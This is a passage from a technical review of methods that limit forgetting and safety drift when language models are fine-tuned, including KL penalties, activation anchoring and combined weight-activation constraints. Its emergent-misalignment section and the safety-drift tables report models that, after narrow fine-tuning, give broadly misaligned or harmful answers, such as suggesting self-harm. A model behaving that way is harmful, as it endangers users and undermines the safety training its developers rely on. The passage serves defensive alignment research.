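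*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did, and suggests that these large updates overwrite what the model learned earlier. But supervised fine-tuning can also change the outputs more, so this observation doesn't show whether the forgetting comes from the change in weights or the change in outputs.

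*Retaining by Doing* supports Shenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning limits forgetting because the model trains on its own answers. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model generated once, before training, still caused considerable forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

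KL divergence on new inputs is therefore a cheap warning sign, but a low value can't replace tests of the old behaviour.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service.

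The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They applied the KL penalty, with λ = 0.1, to these same training examples. The best of the other defences mixed in 5 per cent of ordinary instruction examples. The researchers chose examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and left out refusals.

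The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model graded as misaligned. The narrow questions resemble the training examples, so a high percentage on them means that the model learned the behavior in those examples.

| Training data | General questions: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: selected examples | Narrow questions: no defence | Narrow: KL penalty | Narrow: selected examples |
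|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the broad misalignment in every case, but it also blocked much of the narrow learning. That may be welcome when the learning is harmful, but the penalty does not distinguish harmful learning from useful learning. The selected examples worked slightly better on general questions and left narrow learning intact, but 11 to 15 per cent of the resulting models' general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3 per cent under the KL penalty.

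With a model of 32 billion weights, the KL penalty did better than the selected examples on three of the four data sets. All these figures come from single runs.

Harmless tasks show the reduction in learning more clearly. In one, the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. In another, the model answered questions in Faroese by copying the relevant words from a text. The third used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics.

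| Task | Accuracy before training (per cent) | After ordinary training | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra with swapped symbols (three versions) | 0–1 | 30–38 | 0–1 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols, a task that required it to contradict what it had already learned. It did no harm in Faroese, perhaps because copying words from a text requires less change. In mathematics, it reduced accuracy only slightly at λ = 0.1, but accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent at λ = 0.3. At λ = 1 it was 61.3 per cent, lower than before training.

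The complete failure on swapped symbols is surprising, because by the weighted average above, the new data should still count for 91 per cent at λ = 0.1. The training code may have averaged the ordinary loss over the tokens of a text but summed the KL divergence, which would multiply the effective λ by the length of the text.

### Anchoring activations

Kaczér and colleagues also tested LDIFS, which penalises changes in the activations of every fifth layer. Misalignment on general questions stayed between 3.6 and 26.8 per cent, about the same as without a defence, and changing λ from 0.01 to 1 made hardly any difference. They don't explain why LDIFS failed, but the strongest setting they tried may have been too weak.

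In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found that the effect of an activation penalty depended on the model's random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training data. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances, angles and areas formed by 5,175 cities. Each city appeared only as a code number, so the models had to infer the map from these statements.

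The models were then fine-tuned on a new kind of angle problem. Each training problem used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test problems combined the two. The models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their best test accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. The weights of those that generalised well had usually changed less, with a correlation of −0.40.

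Yang and Park chose four models whose test accuracies after ordinary fine-tuning were between 10 and 23 per cent. They fine-tuned each again while pulling its fifth-layer activations toward their pretrained values. Two improved to between 30 and 40 per cent, and the other two stayed near chance.

Only one of the four forgot less, and the other three forgot as much as before. Its error on the original distance problems after fine-tuning fell from 435 to 183 map units. Under ordinary fine-tuning, this model had one of the three highest peak accuracies in the whole set. This suggests that an activation anchor works only if the reference model's internal map already suits the new task.

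Regularly resetting the reference to the current activations sometimes worked better than keeping it fixed. Two models with good representations ended at 25 to 27 per cent accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning, 17 to 28 per cent with a fixed reference, and 31 to 35 per cent with a regularly reset one. These figures measure new learning, and a fixed reference may still be better for preserving old behaviour.

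Another experiment shows a weakness of output penalties. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good one. When the models imitated its output probabilities, their KL divergence from it fell to 0.03 or less, but after fine-tuning they still scored only 7 per cent on the new test. When they imitated its activations instead, they scored 27 and 28 per cent. Two models can give almost the same predictions on old text and still respond very differently to further training, so a KL penalty that preserves a model's predictions may not preserve how it responds to training.

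The evidence from language models is limited to Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, which learned facts about invented people and places. At the smaller size, pulling a model toward its own earlier activations raised accuracy from 22 per cent to between 24 and 29 per cent on questions that combined two facts. At the larger size, one of the two models improved at every layer and strength tried, but the other improved at only one of three layers.

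### Limiting weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting either weights or activations alone is not enough. Consider a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If fine-tuning changes them by Δh and ΔW, the change in the result is approximately

WΔh + ΔWh

Limiting ΔW does not limit the first term, because the layer's input can still change. If Δh is limited only on a sample of inputs, ΔW can still cause large changes on other inputs.

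The second half of the argument is the usual objection to methods that rely on sampled inputs. The first half applies only if some weights are left unconstrained, because a layer's input changes only when training has altered earlier layers. A limit on all the weights therefore also limits the activations, if only loosely.

Their own method, CWAC, leaves many weights free, so it does need a second constraint. It has two parts:

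1. For one matrix in each protected layer, collect the inputs that occur when the aligned model refuses harmful requests. Find the directions in which these inputs hardly vary, and remove the part of each weight gradient that lies outside them. The matrix then gives nearly the same results on those requests.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features. Select the 100 features most important to refusals, and penalise changes in them on harmful requests during fine-tuning.

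Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on one processor, and finding the directions took 18 minutes. Developers need to do both steps only once per model. Each pass through the fine-tuning data then took 44 to 46 minutes instead of 42.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics, using each part of the method alone and then both together. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three tasks.

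| Model | No protection | Weight limit only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

(Two of these averages differ from the printed ones, which do not match the results for the separate tasks. For Llama-2 with only the weight limit, the paper prints 17.8.)

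Either part alone prevented most of the damage. Using both helped considerably with Llama-3 and Gemma, but only slightly with Llama-2. With Mistral, the weight limit alone was safer than the combination, contrary to the claim that both are necessary. The combination had the highest average accuracy on the new tasks for all four models. The tests used mostly direct harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about more elaborate jailbreaks.

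### Combining the limits in practice

A weight limit, an output penalty and held-out tests have different weaknesses, so a developer has reason to use all three:

1. **Limit the distance from the safety-trained checkpoint.** This is the only one of the three that applies to inputs nobody thought of sampling. It also restrains slow drift over many updates.
2. **Add a KL penalty on old inputs.** It responds to the small but influential weight changes that a distance limit allows. The inputs should include general text and the specific behaviours to be kept, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Penalising changes on the new task's inputs is easier, but it can block the learning that the developer wants.
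3. **Test on inputs that the penalty never used.** Training pushes the model to match its old outputs on the penalised inputs, so good results there may not extend to others. Held-out requests should differ in topic, wording and language.

Guo and colleagues' SafeAnchor combines similar elements, but most of its benefit came from restricting the weight changes. A developer should therefore also try each element alone before combining them.

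If the model behaves well on the penalised inputs but fails the held-out tests, the penalty needs to cover a wider range of inputs. If it fails on both, the penalty is probably too weak. If it does well on both but doesn't learn the new task, the developer can loosen the weight limit first, since the output penalty and the tests will still catch much of the resulting damage. If that doesn't help, the model may lack the capacity to learn the task without forgetting something else.
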